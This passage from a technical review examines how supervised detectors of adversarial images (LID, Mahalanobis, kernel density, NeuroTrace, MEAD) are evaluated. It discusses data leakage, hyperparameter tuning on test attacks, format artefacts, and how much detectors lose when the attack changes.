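With k = 4 and distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is 1.7. With distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4 it is 8.5. Neighbours that all lie at nearly the same distance suggest a high dimension, because in a high-dimensional ball most of the volume is near the surface. (Lee and colleagues print the formula without the reciprocal, which would make high values low. They ran Ma and colleagues' own code, so this is probably a misprint.)

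Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have high LID because clean images vary in relatively few ways, while an attack can usually change every pixel independently. An attacked image therefore tends to leave the thin region that clean images occupy, and its neighbours come from several parts of that region. In their illustration, the LID is 4.36 for the adversarial point and 1.53 for the normal one.

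They train the detector as follows:

1. Take a minibatch of 100 clean images.
2. Make an attacked copy and a noisy copy of each.
3. Run all 300 images through the classifier and record the activations at every layer.
4. At each layer, estimate the LID of all 300 images from their k nearest neighbours among the 100 clean ones.
5. Repeat for the other minibatches, then fit a logistic regression with one LID value per layer as its features.

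Their CIFAR-10 classifier has 26 layers by their count, so the detector has 26 features. They use the labelled adversarial examples both to fit the 26 weights and to choose k, which is 20 for CIFAR-10. At the final softmax layer, adversarial images had clearly higher LID than clean or noisy ones. In the early convolutional layers, the difference was too small to be useful.

### Mahalanobis distance

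Lee and colleagues' detector measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class, in units that take account of how much the features normally vary. For a layer with features f(x), they compute the mean μ_c of each class c from the clean training images. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together:

> Σ = (1/N) · Σ_c Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ, with the inner sum over the images xᵢ of class c

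The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

> M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

A higher M means a more normal input. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each squared deviation by the variance in that direction. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.04, a deviation of 2 gives a squared distance of 1 in the first feature and 100 in the second. Euclidean distance would be the same for both.

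Lee and colleagues also shift each pixel of the input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises M, which they found separates normal and abnormal inputs better. They compute a score M_ℓ at several layers ℓ and combine the scores as Σ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). A logistic regression trained on labelled adversarial, clean and noisy images sets the weights α_ℓ, and a layer that doesn't help gets a weight near zero. They choose ε from 11 values between 0 and 0.2, again using labelled adversarial examples.

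The shared covariance is an odd assumption, because in a typical classifier the features of different classes spread out from the centre in different directions and so have different covariances. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found that the score works because it uses feature directions that contribute little to classification. They sorted the 512 feature directions in the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier by how much clean images vary along them. The top 9 directions alone classified 94.1% of images correctly, the same as all 512, while the other 503 classified only 20.5% correctly. But the 503 low-variance directions were better for detection, with an AUROC of 94.05% when house-number images were the abnormal inputs, compared with 88.09% for the top 9.

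FGSM examples also vary unusually widely along the low-variance directions. This is plausibly because an ordinary attack optimises only the classifier's decision, and its objective has no term to keep values along directions the classifier barely uses within their normal range. An attacker who knew about the detector could add one.

### How much each detector learns from labelled examples

The three older detectors take most of their structure from clean images and use the attack only to set a few numbers. NeuroTrace, which Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues published in 2026, depends much more heavily on labelled examples. It converts each input's path through the classifier into a graph whose nodes are active neurons or channels and whose edges are the connections between them. A three-layer graph neural network then learns to separate clean from adversarial graphs.

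| Detector | From clean images or the classifier alone | From labelled adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and uncertainty | Density and uncertainty formulas | Two weights; in later versions also the bandwidth σ |
| LID | Distances to clean neighbours | One weight per layer; the number of neighbours k |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and shared covariance | One weight per layer; the pixel shift ε |
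| NeuroTrace | The graph for each input | All the weights of a graph neural network |

On CIFAR-10, a NeuroTrace graph has on average about 2,330 nodes and 109,000 edges, and the network trains on 1,600 graphs per attack. Each graph took 16 to 21 seconds to build on average, so a large test set is slow to build. A model with this many weights can detect subtler signs of an attack than a logistic regression with two features, but it can also more easily pick up accidental differences between the clean and attacked files. The checks below therefore matter more for it.

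### The same image in training and test

The procedure turns each photograph into at least three near-identical images. Suppose a researcher pools the clean, noisy and adversarial versions and randomly assigns 80% of them to training and 20% to testing. For 96% of the test images, at least one other version of the same photograph will be in the training set.

When versions of the same photograph appear in both the training and test sets, the effect on the detector's score depends on their labels. In a mixture of attacks, the FGSM and PGD versions of a photograph are both labelled adversarial, so a detector that memorises photographs scores higher. If the data contains one clean and one adversarial version of each photograph, the version in training has the opposite label to the one in the test set, and memorising it can lower the score. A researcher can check for this leakage by giving each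 photograph an identifier, splitting by identifier, and comparing the score with that of a random split. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues split by input to prevent this kind of leakage.

The LID algorithm has a less obvious version of the problem. As printed, it compares each attacked image with a minibatch containing the clean image it was made from, and Ma and colleagues prepare their test images the same way. The attacked image therefore has one extremely close neighbour that it would not have in real use. In the earlier example with distances 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, adding the source image at distance 0.1 replaces the furthest neighbour and cuts the LID estimate from 8.5 to 1.0. The effect is smaller with 20 neighbours. Always skipping the nearest neighbour would mostly avoid the problem, but would then treat clean images differently. A cleaner test would take the reference images from the classifier's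 training set and check whether the AUROC changes.

The measurements of how leakage affects scores come from other tasks. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) deliberately leaked data between the training and test parts of a driving dataset used for object detection. Scores rose by more than 12% at each of the first two leakage steps when the split started clean, but further leakage never raised them by more than 5% once the split already leaked. The paper therefore proposes testing a split by leaking 10% and then 20% of the data. If the score rises by 5% or less at either step, the original split probably leaks already. These thresholds come from a single dataset, so they would need recalibrating for adversarial example detectors.

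Splitting by file also misses near-copies within a dataset. *Datamodels* (2022) asked annotators to find CIFAR-10 test images that show the same scene as a training image. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found leakage within and between visual datasets, and showed that models memorise near-identical images as well as exact copies. Density, LID and Mahalanobis detectors score an input by its distance from clean reference images, so a test photograph with a near-copy among those images looks unusually normal. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* recommends removing the copies from the training set, or from the test set if that isn't possible.

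### Settings tuned on the test attack

Lee and colleagues choose their detector's settings using examples of the test attack made from images outside the test set. This is legitimate in an attack-aware test, though it adds to the advantage of knowing the attack. Choosing settings on the test images is an error, and it is most harmful when the test set is small.

Suppose 11 settings all have a true accuracy of 95%, and their measured accuracies differ only by independent random error. On 400 test inputs, the number NeuroTrace uses for each attack, the highest measured accuracy will overestimate the true accuracy by 1.7 percentage points on average. On 18,000 inputs, the overestimate is under 0.3 points. In practice, the settings are tested on the same images, so their errors are correlated and the overestimate is smaller. The chosen setting would score lower, on average, on new test images.

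For each dataset, Ma and colleagues choose the bandwidth or number of neighbours with the highest AUROC averaged across all five attacks, so the settings aren't fitted to any single attack. They also train detectors on one attack and test them on the others, but with settings they chose using examples of every attack. If tuning on an attack counts as using it, these tests are not fully attack-agnostic.

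A researcher can expose this advantage by choosing the settings on a different attack, or on clean images alone, and repeating the test. Plotting the score against a setting also shows how much the detector depends on it. In Ma and colleagues' plots, LID depends less on its number of neighbours than kernel density does on its bandwidth. The best bandwidth was 3.79 for MNIST and 0.26 for CIFAR-10, so a poor guess could greatly lower a kernel-density detector's score.

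### Large budgets and weak attacks

Aldahdooh and colleagues measured the effect of the perturbation budget directly. They trained a new detector for each budget of FGSM on CIFAR-10, with budgets in brightness levels out of 255:

| FGSM budget | LID: attacks caught | LID: clean images flagged | Kernel density and uncertainty: attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 53.0% | 3.8% | 35.0% |
| 16 | 81.2% | 1.4% | 33.2% |
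| 32 | 94.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For LID, raising the attack budget from 8 to 32 increases the detection rate by 41 points and lowers the false positive rate. The larger budget helps the attacker little, because classification accuracy under attack falls only from 14.5% to 11.3%. A sensible attacker would therefore stay near 8, where LID misses almost half the attacks. A paper that reported only the result at 32 would describe LID's performance against an attack that few people would have reason to use.

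The last column shows that large changes are not always easier to detect. At a budget of 32, the kernel-density detector flagged almost nothing, clean or adversarial, even though it had trained on that exact attack.

The choice of attack can have a similar effect. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) rebuilt a detector that reads the classifier's inner layers. It caught 99% of examples from FGSM and another simple attack. Against the stronger Carlini-Wagner attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of clean images.

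Two papers can disagree about which attack is harder to detect. For LID on CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues report an AUROC of 82.4% on a one-step gradient attack and 98.9% on the Carlini-Wagner attack. Lee and colleagues report 99.7% and 82.2% in their attack-aware results for the same detector on ResNet. The cause is unclear because the two papers used different classifiers and attack code, but perturbation size may be part of it. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the average L-infinity change was three times as large for FGSM, the one-step attack, as for Carlini-Wagner. Such results are much easier to compare when papers report a curve of scores over several perturbation budgets, with the attack's success rate at each.

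### Failed attacks and mislabelled clean images

Counting failed attacks as adversarial examples can raise or lower the detector's score. Suppose an attack on 1,000 images fails on 560 of them, close to the FGSM failure rate in one of Lee and colleagues' house-number experiments, and the detector catches 70% of the 440 successes, which is the rate that matters for security. If it also catches 95% of the failures, because the perturbation is just as visible in them, the combined detection rate is 84%. If it catches only 20% of the failures, because the classifier processes them almost normally, the combined rate is 42%.

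Dropping the failures fixes this but creates a smaller problem, because the remaining adversarial examples come from photographs that were easy to attack, while the clean class may still contain all the photographs. For example, a high-confidence version of the Carlini-Wagner attack left Aldahdooh and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier correct on 46.5% of images, so the successes came from only about half the test set. A detector could then score well partly by recognising photographs that were close to a decision boundary before anyone altered them. Researchers can avoid this by also dropping the clean and noisy versions of the photographs on which the attack failed. They can check whether the selection mattered by testing whether the detector's scores on unaltered images predict which attacks will succeed.

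Keeping only the clean images that the classifier labels correctly can also make a detector look better than it is. Ma and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier mislabels 15.4% of clean images, and a deployed system would still receive such images. Suppose a detector flags 3% of correctly labelled clean images and 40% of mislabelled ones, about which the classifier is often uncertain. The published false positive rate would be 3%, but the rate in deployment would be 8.7%. The extra flags are false alarms about an attack, although some operators might welcome them because the classifier was wrong on those images anyway. Reporting the false positive rate separately for mislabelled clean images would show how common these false alarms are.

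### Rounding, file formats and blank borders

A detector can also learn to recognise how an image was produced. Common image formats store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but attack software usually works with decimals. For example, an FGSM step of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 can move a clean pixel from level 128 to 135.65, which an 8-bit file can't store. If the researcher feeds attacked images into the detector straight from memory, it could separate them perfectly from clean images by checking for fractional levels. That rule would fail against any attacker who has to upload an ordinary image file.

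Rounding can also undo the attack. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) notes that the classifier may label the image correctly again after rounding, and therefore reports results on images mapped back to the 0–255 range. Attacks that search for the smallest possible change are the most likely to fail this way, because their changes can be smaller than half a level. Evaluators can check for these effects by saving clean and attacked images in the same 8-bit format, reloading them, and confirming that each attack still works before training and testing the detector. A large fall in AUROC would show that the detector had relied on fractional pixel values.

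Lossy compression raises the same issue, because JPEG files contain traces of compression that PNG files do not. If the clean images are JPEGs and the researcher saves the attacked ones as PNGs, the detector can learn to separate them by format. Compression also weakens some perturbations. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) tested this on detectors of AI-generated images, not detectors of adversarial examples. Light JPEG compression at quality 90 slightly improved their performance under attack, but heavier compression eventually cancelled the benefit. Researchers can test for a format effect by recompressing both classes with identical settings.

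The best-documented artefact comes from the dataset. Carlini and Wagner examined a detector that uses principal component analysis, which describes images by components ordered from most to least variance. On MNIST, adversarial images had much more weight than clean ones on the last components because of the border. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a 28 × 28 grid, so the outer pixels of a clean image are nearly always exactly zero, and typical attacks make them slightly positive. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no blank border. An attacker could avoid detection on MNIST by leaving the border pixels unchanged.

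Carlini and Wagner found this by checking which pixels produced the signal and then repeating the test on a second dataset. The noisy copies in the standard procedure provide another check because random noise also fills in blank borders and creates fractional pixel values. A detector that relies on either artifact would flag many noisy images as adversarial, so the false positive rate on noisy images is worth reporting separately. Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues describe training and test sets with only clean and adversarial inputs, which leaves out this check.

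## Why are supervised detectors tested on the attack they were trained on?

Researchers routinely run attack-aware tests, even though these tests give the defender information that many real defenders would not have. The reasons are both statistical and practical, but most of them support a weaker conclusion than "this detector works".

### Training and test data from one distribution

Supervised learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution. Under that assumption, the natural test is new images altered by the same attack, because training is meant to reduce the detector's error on such images.

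The test also comes with a guarantee. Let D be a finished detector and R_a(D) its true error rate on an equal mixture of clean images and examples of attack a. If a researcher tests D on n independent inputs from this mixture, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that with at least 95% probability the measured error rate will be within

> √(ln 40 / 2n)

of R_a(D). This margin is 6.8 percentage points for 400 test inputs and 1.0 point for 18,000.

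The guarantee doesn't extend to another attack b. The clean half of the mixture stays the same, so the error rate changes by half the difference in detection rates:

> R_b(D) − R_a(D) = ½ (TPR on a − TPR on b)

A detector that catches every example of attack a and none of attack b has an error rate 50 points higher on b. Testing it on more images from a would not reveal this gap.

The assumption is a problem in security because an attacker chooses the test distribution. Drenkow and colleagues point out that attackers' strategies can vary widely even when the threat model is well defined. Testing on the same attack is therefore a sound way to check that the detector learned what it could from its training data, but it gives no evidence that the next attack will resemble that data.

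### A practical ceiling for one design

The attack-aware score also helps explain a poor cross-attack score. Suppose a detector scores 70% on attack b after training on attack a. If it scores 95% after training on b, its features separate b from clean inputs, and the problem is what it learned from a. If it still scores about 70%, more varied training data would probably not help much, and the researcher needs better features.

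Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues first test whether their graphs can distinguish clean from adversarial inputs when the attack is the same in training and testing. They take AUROCs of 99.45% to 99.98% on six image attacks as evidence that the graphs contain a strong signal.

Drenkow and colleagues object that a detector's high score could come from its method or from its access to attack data, and an attack-aware test alone can't separate the two. To find out which, they refit the detectors of Lee and colleagues and of Ma and colleagues without any adversarial examples.

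The ceiling also applies only to the detector design being tested. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained and tested their detector on Carlini-Wagner examples from Tiny-ImageNet, and it had an AUROC of 91.68% with one image encoder. Using the model's highest class probability as the score, which requires no detector training, gave 99.50%.

### Why a cross-attack score is sometimes higher

A trained detector only approximates the ideal one for its attack, and training on a different attack sometimes gives a better approximation.

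Suppose a detector uses 100 independent features, each with variance 1. Attack A shifts the average input by 1 unit in some direction, and attack B shifts it by 3 units in the same direction. The defender has 100 clean and 100 adversarial training examples. The detector estimates the direction of the shift from the difference between the clean and adversarial averages, then scores each input by its position along that direction.

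Random error in the averages tilts the estimated direction away from the true one, much more so for the smaller shift. On new examples of A, the detector trained on A has an AUROC of about 66%, while the one trained on B has about 74%. A detector using the true direction would have 76%. The attack-aware detector does worse here because A's smaller shift makes the direction harder to learn from its training examples.

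This may explain why, on Tiny-ImageNet with the same encoder as above, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's detector did about as well on AutoAttack after training on PGD (92.20%) as after training on AutoAttack itself (91.04%). Their AutoAttack test on that dataset used an iterative mode similar to PGD, so the PGD examples were probably relevant training data.

A cross-attack detector may also have more varied training data. Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, trained a detector on estimates of how much each neuron in a late layer contributes to the classifier's output. Their "baseline" test used the same pool of attacks for training and testing. They then held out one combination of attack algorithm and norm at a time, trained on the rest, and tested on that combination. AUROC rose from 96.7% to 97.3% on MNIST and fell from 96.6% to 96.5% on CIFAR-10.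 The training data could still include the same algorithm under another norm, so the held-out attacks were not always very new. The second test also rebalanced the data, which can change how much each attack counts in the overall score.

Many small gains are probably noise. In Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues' cross-threat test, five of the six AUROCs were higher than in the attack-aware test. The cross-threat figures are all consistent with a test set of 30 clean and 30 adversarial inputs, compared with 200 of each in the attack-aware test. For example, an accuracy of 98.33% is 59 correct answers out of 60, and an AUROC of 99.89% is 899 correctly ordered pairs out of 900. The largest of the five gains was 0.55 points, which is smaller than the standard error of roughly 0.9 points for an AUROC near 99.6% with so few inputs.

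Ma and colleagues' kernel-density detector had an AUROC of 68.38% on BIM-A examples after training on BIM-A and 69.15% after training on a one-step attack. The detector uses a single feature, so training only determines whether high or low values count as suspicious. On identical test data, the two AUROCs would therefore be equal or add up to 100%. The gain must have come from something other than training, such as newly drawn noise in the test images.

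### A condition that a good detector should meet

A detector that can't recognise an attack after training on labelled examples of it is unlikely to recognise that attack without them. The attack-aware test is therefore a useful first check, and some published detectors fail it. Aldahdooh and colleagues retrained two older detectors for each of 17 white-box attack settings on Tiny-ImageNet. The detector based on kernel density and uncertainty caught no adversarial examples in seven settings, and LID caught none in five.

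In those 12 cases the detectors flagged no clean images either, so they labelled every input clean. The training procedure counts noisy copies as clean, which makes the clean class about twice as large as the adversarial one. With this imbalance, a logistic regression on weak features can give every input less than a 50% probability of being adversarial. The features might still rank adversarial inputs somewhat above clean ones, which would show in the AUROC but not at a fixed threshold.

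A detector can also fail because it learned the wrong rule from a useful feature. For example, the uncertainty detector that scored 25.5% on MNIST in Ma and colleagues' attack-aware test would have scored 74.5% with its ranking reversed. The condition is therefore only a strong rule of thumb.

Success on the training attack shows much less about a detector than failure does. On BIM-B examples from CIFAR-10, Ma and colleagues' attack-aware scores were 99.78% for LID and 97.32% for uncertainty. When the detectors were trained on a one-step attack instead, LID scored 91.61% and uncertainty scored 2.65%, which almost exactly reverses its earlier ranking of the examples. The attack-aware scores did not indicate that the two would differ so much.

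### How the protocol spread

The protocol also persists because each new paper has to compare its detector with earlier ones. Feinman and colleagues (2017) provided the framework but pooled their attacks, and Ma and colleagues (2018) adapted it to test each attack separately. Lee and colleagues (2018) adopted that comparison, with LID as a main competitor, and added results for unknown attacks. Aldahdooh and colleagues (2021) also retrained the older detectors separately for each attack.

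Ma and colleagues mainly wanted to describe the regions where adversarial examples lie. They called their detector a "baseline classifier" and left robust detection across variations of an attack to future work. Later papers used much the same test, but to rank detectors as defences.

Researchers knew early on that they could test a detector on attacks it wasn't trained on. In their summary of earlier work, Fidel and colleagues report that a 2017 detector by Metzen and colleagues was 79% to 97% accurate when trained and tested on the same attack, but scored much lower when tested on a different one.

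Comparability is a reasonable aim, but it requires more than a shared protocol. Copying a score from one paper into another's table can be very misleading. For example, Ma and colleagues and Lee and colleagues report conflicting results for LID. A fair comparison requires running both detectors on the same classifier and adversarial images.

A researcher who trains and tests a detector on each of several attacks can get cross-attack scores with little extra work, because the detectors and test sets already exist. With five attacks, testing every detector on every test set gives 25 scores, of which five are attack-aware and 20 are cross-attack. Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained detectors on each of five attacks for nine combinations of dataset and encoder, enough for 180 cross-attack scores, but published only the 36 for detectors trained on PGD. The need to compare with older work justifies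 including attack-aware scores, but it is a poor reason to leave out cross-attack scores.

### Defenders who know the attack

Some defenders may know which attack they will face. Free software libraries such as CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contain most of the standard attacks, and an attacker with little expertise would plausibly run one of these attacks with its default settings. The defender could run the same software and train the detector on the results. This argument depends on how attackers behave, which detector experiments can't test because the researchers generate the attacks themselves.

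Even if the argument is right, knowing the name of the tool may not be enough. Aldahdooh and colleagues tested detectors on attacks computed against a surrogate, a substitute classifier that an attacker trains when the real one is out of reach. Their CIFAR-10 surrogate had the same architecture as the real classifier plus one dropout layer. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that LID caught:

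| Attack | Computed on the real classifier | Computed on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 8 | 53.0% | 49.4% |
| BIM, budget 8 | 88.1% | 3.8% |
| PGD (L-infinity), budget 8 | 94.4% | 2.8% |
| DeepFool | 63.6% | 88.4% |

Aldahdooh and colleagues give the same false positive rates for both columns, which suggests that they used the same trained detectors. If so, a defender who correctly guessed the algorithm and the budget would still have missed almost every BIM and PGD example, because the attacker had computed them on a slightly different network. DeepFool examples, however, became easier to catch when they were computed on that network.

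Aldahdooh and colleagues write in their review that supervised detectors would be the more efficient choice if the number of attack algorithms were limited, but that it is not. Although they say supervised detectors generally perform better on known attacks, they recommend that researchers concentrate on detectors trained only on clean examples.

Its own results make the advantage on known attacks look less certain. Across the white-box attacks on CIFAR-10, LID caught 67.1% of adversarial examples on average, with a false positive rate of 10.0%, even though it was retrained for each attack. NIC, which is trained only on clean examples and checks whether activations follow their usual patterns from layer to layer, caught 78.7% with a false positive rate of 10.1%. Although labelled examples help a given detector design, the choice of design can matter more.

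### The critics' case

*Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (Cheng, Hussein and colleagues, 2022) argues that supervised defenders are always behind attackers, because they have to learn about each type of attack before they can train against it. They may also have to maintain many detectors. The paper calls the assumption that defenders know the attacks in advance "not realistic". *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) makes a similar objection and adds that some detectors implicitly assume knowledge of the attack's parameters as well as its type.

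Granese and colleagues make two separate criticisms. They argue that testing on a single, implicitly known attack gives an "overoptimistic" view of a detector, and that it can also bias comparisons between detectors. They illustrate the first problem with points in a plane. A small classifier separates two groups of 300 points, and PGD attacks it with one of two objectives. The cross-entropy objective pushes points into the other group's region, while the Gini objective pushes them towards the area where the classifier is least certain. A simple detector then had these accuracies:

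| Detector trained on | Tested on cross-entropy attack | Tested on Gini attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy attack | 71% | 62% |
| Gini attack | 63% | 87% |
| Both | 66.3% | 79.8% |

Within each column, training on the attack used in the test adds 8 points for cross-entropy and 25 for Gini. Training on both attacks recovers part of that difference. The example is small and the two attacks had different budgets (1.2 and 5), so it shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how large it is for real images.

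A biased comparison is arguably worse than an inflated score, because it can lead a defender to choose the wrong detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three versions of their detector on Flow, the attack that warps CIFAR-10 images. In the attack-aware test, the version with the ConvNeXt encoder ranked first, with an AUROC of 99.93%. When trained on PGD and tested on Flow, it ranked last with 92.06%, and the ViT-B/16 version ranked first with 96.60%. The attack-aware ranking predicted the cross-attack ranking poorly, though this isn't a pure comparison of detectors because each version faced attacks computed on its own encoder.

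The attack-aware score still has uses, though these criticisms are strong reasons not to make it the headline result. Cheng and colleagues themselves treat supervised two-class training as an "upper bound" and measure how close their own detector comes to it. *A Halfspace-Mass Depth-Based Method for Adversarial Attack Detection* (Picot, Granese and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by a group that includes all five MEAD authors, evaluates a supervised detector against other methods. Their objection to single-attack tests evidently didn't extend to all use of labelled adversarial examples.

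### How recent papers use the setting

Papers from 2026 often keep the attack-aware test and add a harder one. Vashagh and Razavi-Far present the attack-aware test as the "standard" setting, then use the cross-attack test to check whether their detector relies only on artefacts of PGD. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* changes the dataset in one test and the attack in another, which makes it easier to tell which change caused a drop in performance.

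Ben Hmida, Khan and colleagues give the most explicit justification for this practice. Their detector was perfectly accurate on each of their two malware attacks when trained and tested on the same attack. They take this as evidence that the method can work on malware, but say the malware tests cover too few attacks to show the same breadth of robustness as their image tests. They also say they have not tested an attacker who tries to evade the detector.

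## How much does a detector lose when the attack changes?

The loss ranges from almost nothing to complete failure, sometimes for the same detector. Measuring the loss requires an attack-aware score and a cross-attack score on the same test attack, and few papers publish both.

### Training on FGSM alone

In 2018, Lee and colleagues published AUROCs for detectors trained on the test attack and for the same detectors trained on FGSM. They covered three detectors, two types of network (DenseNet and ResNet) and three datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs). Leaving out the tests on FGSM itself, there are 54 pairs of scores, and training on FGSM gave the lower score in 48. The table gives the average fall in percentage points over the six combinations of network and dataset, with the largest fall in brackets.

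| Detector | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and confidence | 36.5 (93.7) | 6.7 (22.4) | 3.3 (8.7) |
| LID | 14.2 (41.1) | 12.8 (25.1) | 6.5 (11.7) |
| Mahalanobis | 0.7 (1.8) | 7.3 (23.5) | 1.4 (5.4) |

After training on FGSM, BIM was the easiest of the three attacks for the Mahalanobis detector to recognise, but by far the hardest for the kernel density detector. BIM would be expected to be the easiest for both, because it is FGSM repeated in smaller steps.

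A simple model helps in reading such results. Suppose the detector adds up its features with fixed weights, and each attack moves the average features without changing their spread. Measure these moves in units of the features' normal variation. Let the test attack move the average by a distance d, at an angle θ to the move made by the training attack. A detector that is ideal for the training attack then scores, on the test attack,

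> AUROC = Φ(d · cos θ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a detector trained on the test attack itself, θ is zero. The two AUROCs together therefore give θ, at least roughly, since real features don't meet the assumptions exactly. Four of Lee and colleagues' results cover most of the range:

| Detector and test attack | Network and data | Trained on the test attack | Trained on FGSM | Implied angle |
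|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, Carlini-Wagner | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 95.84% | 93.90% | about 27° |
| Mahalanobis, DeepFool | ResNet, SVHN | 95.73% | 72.20% | about 70° |
| LID, BIM | ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 96.89% | 55.82% | about 85° |
| Kernel density, BIM | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 96.80% | 3.10% | about 180° |

The last two rows show different kinds of failure. LID's 55.82% is close to chance, so its scores barely distinguish BIM images from clean ones. Kernel density's 3.10% means that it rated the clean image as more suspicious than the attacked one in 96.9% of pairs. It separates the two almost perfectly, but in the wrong order. Reversing its ranking would give 96.90%, slightly better than the detector trained on BIM, but would also lower kernel density's result on FGSM from 85.96% to 14.04%.

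The reversal probably comes from the classifier's confidence, which is one of this detector's two features. FGSM takes one large step and often leaves the classifier with low confidence. BIM can keep raising the loss after the label has changed, until the classifier is more confident in the wrong label than it usually is in the right one. A detector trained on FGSM would learn to associate low confidence with attacks, and would then rate BIM examples as less likely to be adversarial than typical clean inputs. Perturbation size doesn't explain the reversal, because the average L-infinity perturbation on that network was 0.21 for FGSM and 0.22 for BIM.

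However, the kernel density detector does not fail on BIM in every setting. On house-number images with DenseNet, it scored 83.28% on BIM after training on FGSM and 82.06% after training on BIM.

The Mahalanobis detector's loss on DeepFool is just as uneven. On house-number images, its score fell by 23.5 points with ResNet but by only 1.6 with DenseNet, even though DeepFool's changes were almost as large there. The layer weights and pixel shift that suited FGSM evidently also suited DeepFool examples on DenseNet, but not on ResNet. Lee and colleagues conclude that their detector, trained on FGSM, can accurately detect much more complex attacks. Their table supports this for BIM and Carlini-Wagner, but only partly for DeepFool.

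### When the network changes as well

Mao and colleagues report some of the worst transfer results from this period. In 2019 they compared LID and Mahalanobis with their own detector, the neighbour context encoder, a small transformer that takes as input the distances and class labels of an example's 50 nearest neighbours. They trained all three detectors on FGSM or BIM and tested them on DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner. LID and Mahalanobis scored around 50% after training on BIM. Mao and colleagues conclude that these two detectors capture only the attack they were trained on.

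Those scores come from the tests that also switched networks, from ShuffleNet in training to ResNet in the test. The paper's other results make it possible to change one thing at a time. Here the test is always Carlini-Wagner on ResNet, with CIFAR-10 images:

| Detector | Trained on Carlini-Wagner, ResNet | Trained on BIM, ResNet | Trained on BIM, ShuffleNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 88.76% | 78.86% | 50.17% |
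| Mahalanobis | 97.36% | 93.72% | 50.05% |
| Neighbour context encoder | 97.57% | 94.60% | 58.84% |

Changing the attack cost between 3 and 10 points. Changing the network as well cost another 29 to 44.

The mismatch between networks probably doesn't explain the poor results, because training on ResNet and testing on ShuffleNet did no harm. The Mahalanobis detector trained on ResNet's BIM examples scored 67.15% on ShuffleNet's Carlini-Wagner examples, above the 62.16% it reached when trained on those same Carlini-Wagner examples. The neighbour context encoder also did better, with 84.31% against 82.89%. Training on ShuffleNet's BIM examples gave poor results even against a different attack on the same network, with 55.71% for Mahalanobis and 61.87% for the neighbour context encoder. These examples seem to have been poor training data for detecting anything except BIM on ShuffleNet, where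 the Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 98.68%. The paper doesn't explain why.

A detector can also have a low cross-attack score because it scored low before the attack changed. On ShuffleNet, Mahalanobis lost only 6.5 points when the training attack changed from Carlini-Wagner to BIM, because its score was already low. The neighbour context encoder lost 21 points and still scored higher than Mahalanobis after the change.

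### MEAD: every attack must be caught

In a toy experiment with two attacks, Granese and colleagues trained a detector on one and tested it on the other. Its accuracy was 9 or 24 points lower than on the attack it was trained on, depending on which attack that was. They had set the attack budgets so that both attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to 50%, which shows that two attacks can harm a classifier equally and still differ greatly for a detector.

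Their evaluation framework, MEAD, applies this idea to real images. It runs a group of attacks on each test image and counts the detector as correct only if it flags every attack that succeeded. In effect, an image's score is the lowest score among its attacked versions.

MEAD's rule can sharply lower a detector's detection rate when the detector misses different images under different attacks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of each attack in a group. If it always misses the same images, its rate under MEAD is still 90%. If its misses are independent across attacks, the rate is 66% for four attacks and 28% for twelve, one fewer than in MEAD's largest groups.

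The rule also lowers the score that a random detector would get. If n attacks succeed on each image and the detector assigns scores at random, the clean image gets the lowest of the n + 1 scores with probability 1/(n + 1). The AUROC equals this probability, which is 20% for four attacks. Granese and colleagues call the detector that combines kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty worse than random in most settings, but many of its scores are above this lower baseline. A MEAD score below 50% therefore need not mean that the detector tends to score clean images higher than attacked ones.

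They trained three supervised detectors on a single attack, PGD with an L-infinity budget of about 8 brightness levels. The third, NSS, uses natural scene statistics, regularities in pixel values that ordinary photographs share. Averaged over the norm-based groups on CIFAR-10, the results were poor:

| Detector | AUROC under MEAD | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 71.8% | 66.1% |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | 53.0% | 95.2% |
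| LID | 64.0% | 81.8% |

These figures mix the effect of unseen attacks with the effect of the worst-case rule. The L1 results separate them best, because each L1 group contains only PGD, run with four different objectives for the attacker to maximise. Scoring one objective at a time leaves a single unseen attack and takes the rule out of play. The table gives average AUROCs over seven L1 budgets:

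| Detector | Cross-entropy | Kullback-Leibler | Gini | Fisher-Rao | All four must be caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSS | 67.4% | 67.1% | 67.8% | 67.6% | 62.9% |
| Kernel density and uncertainty | 70.0% | 70.0% | 74.3% | 69.8% | 50.9% |
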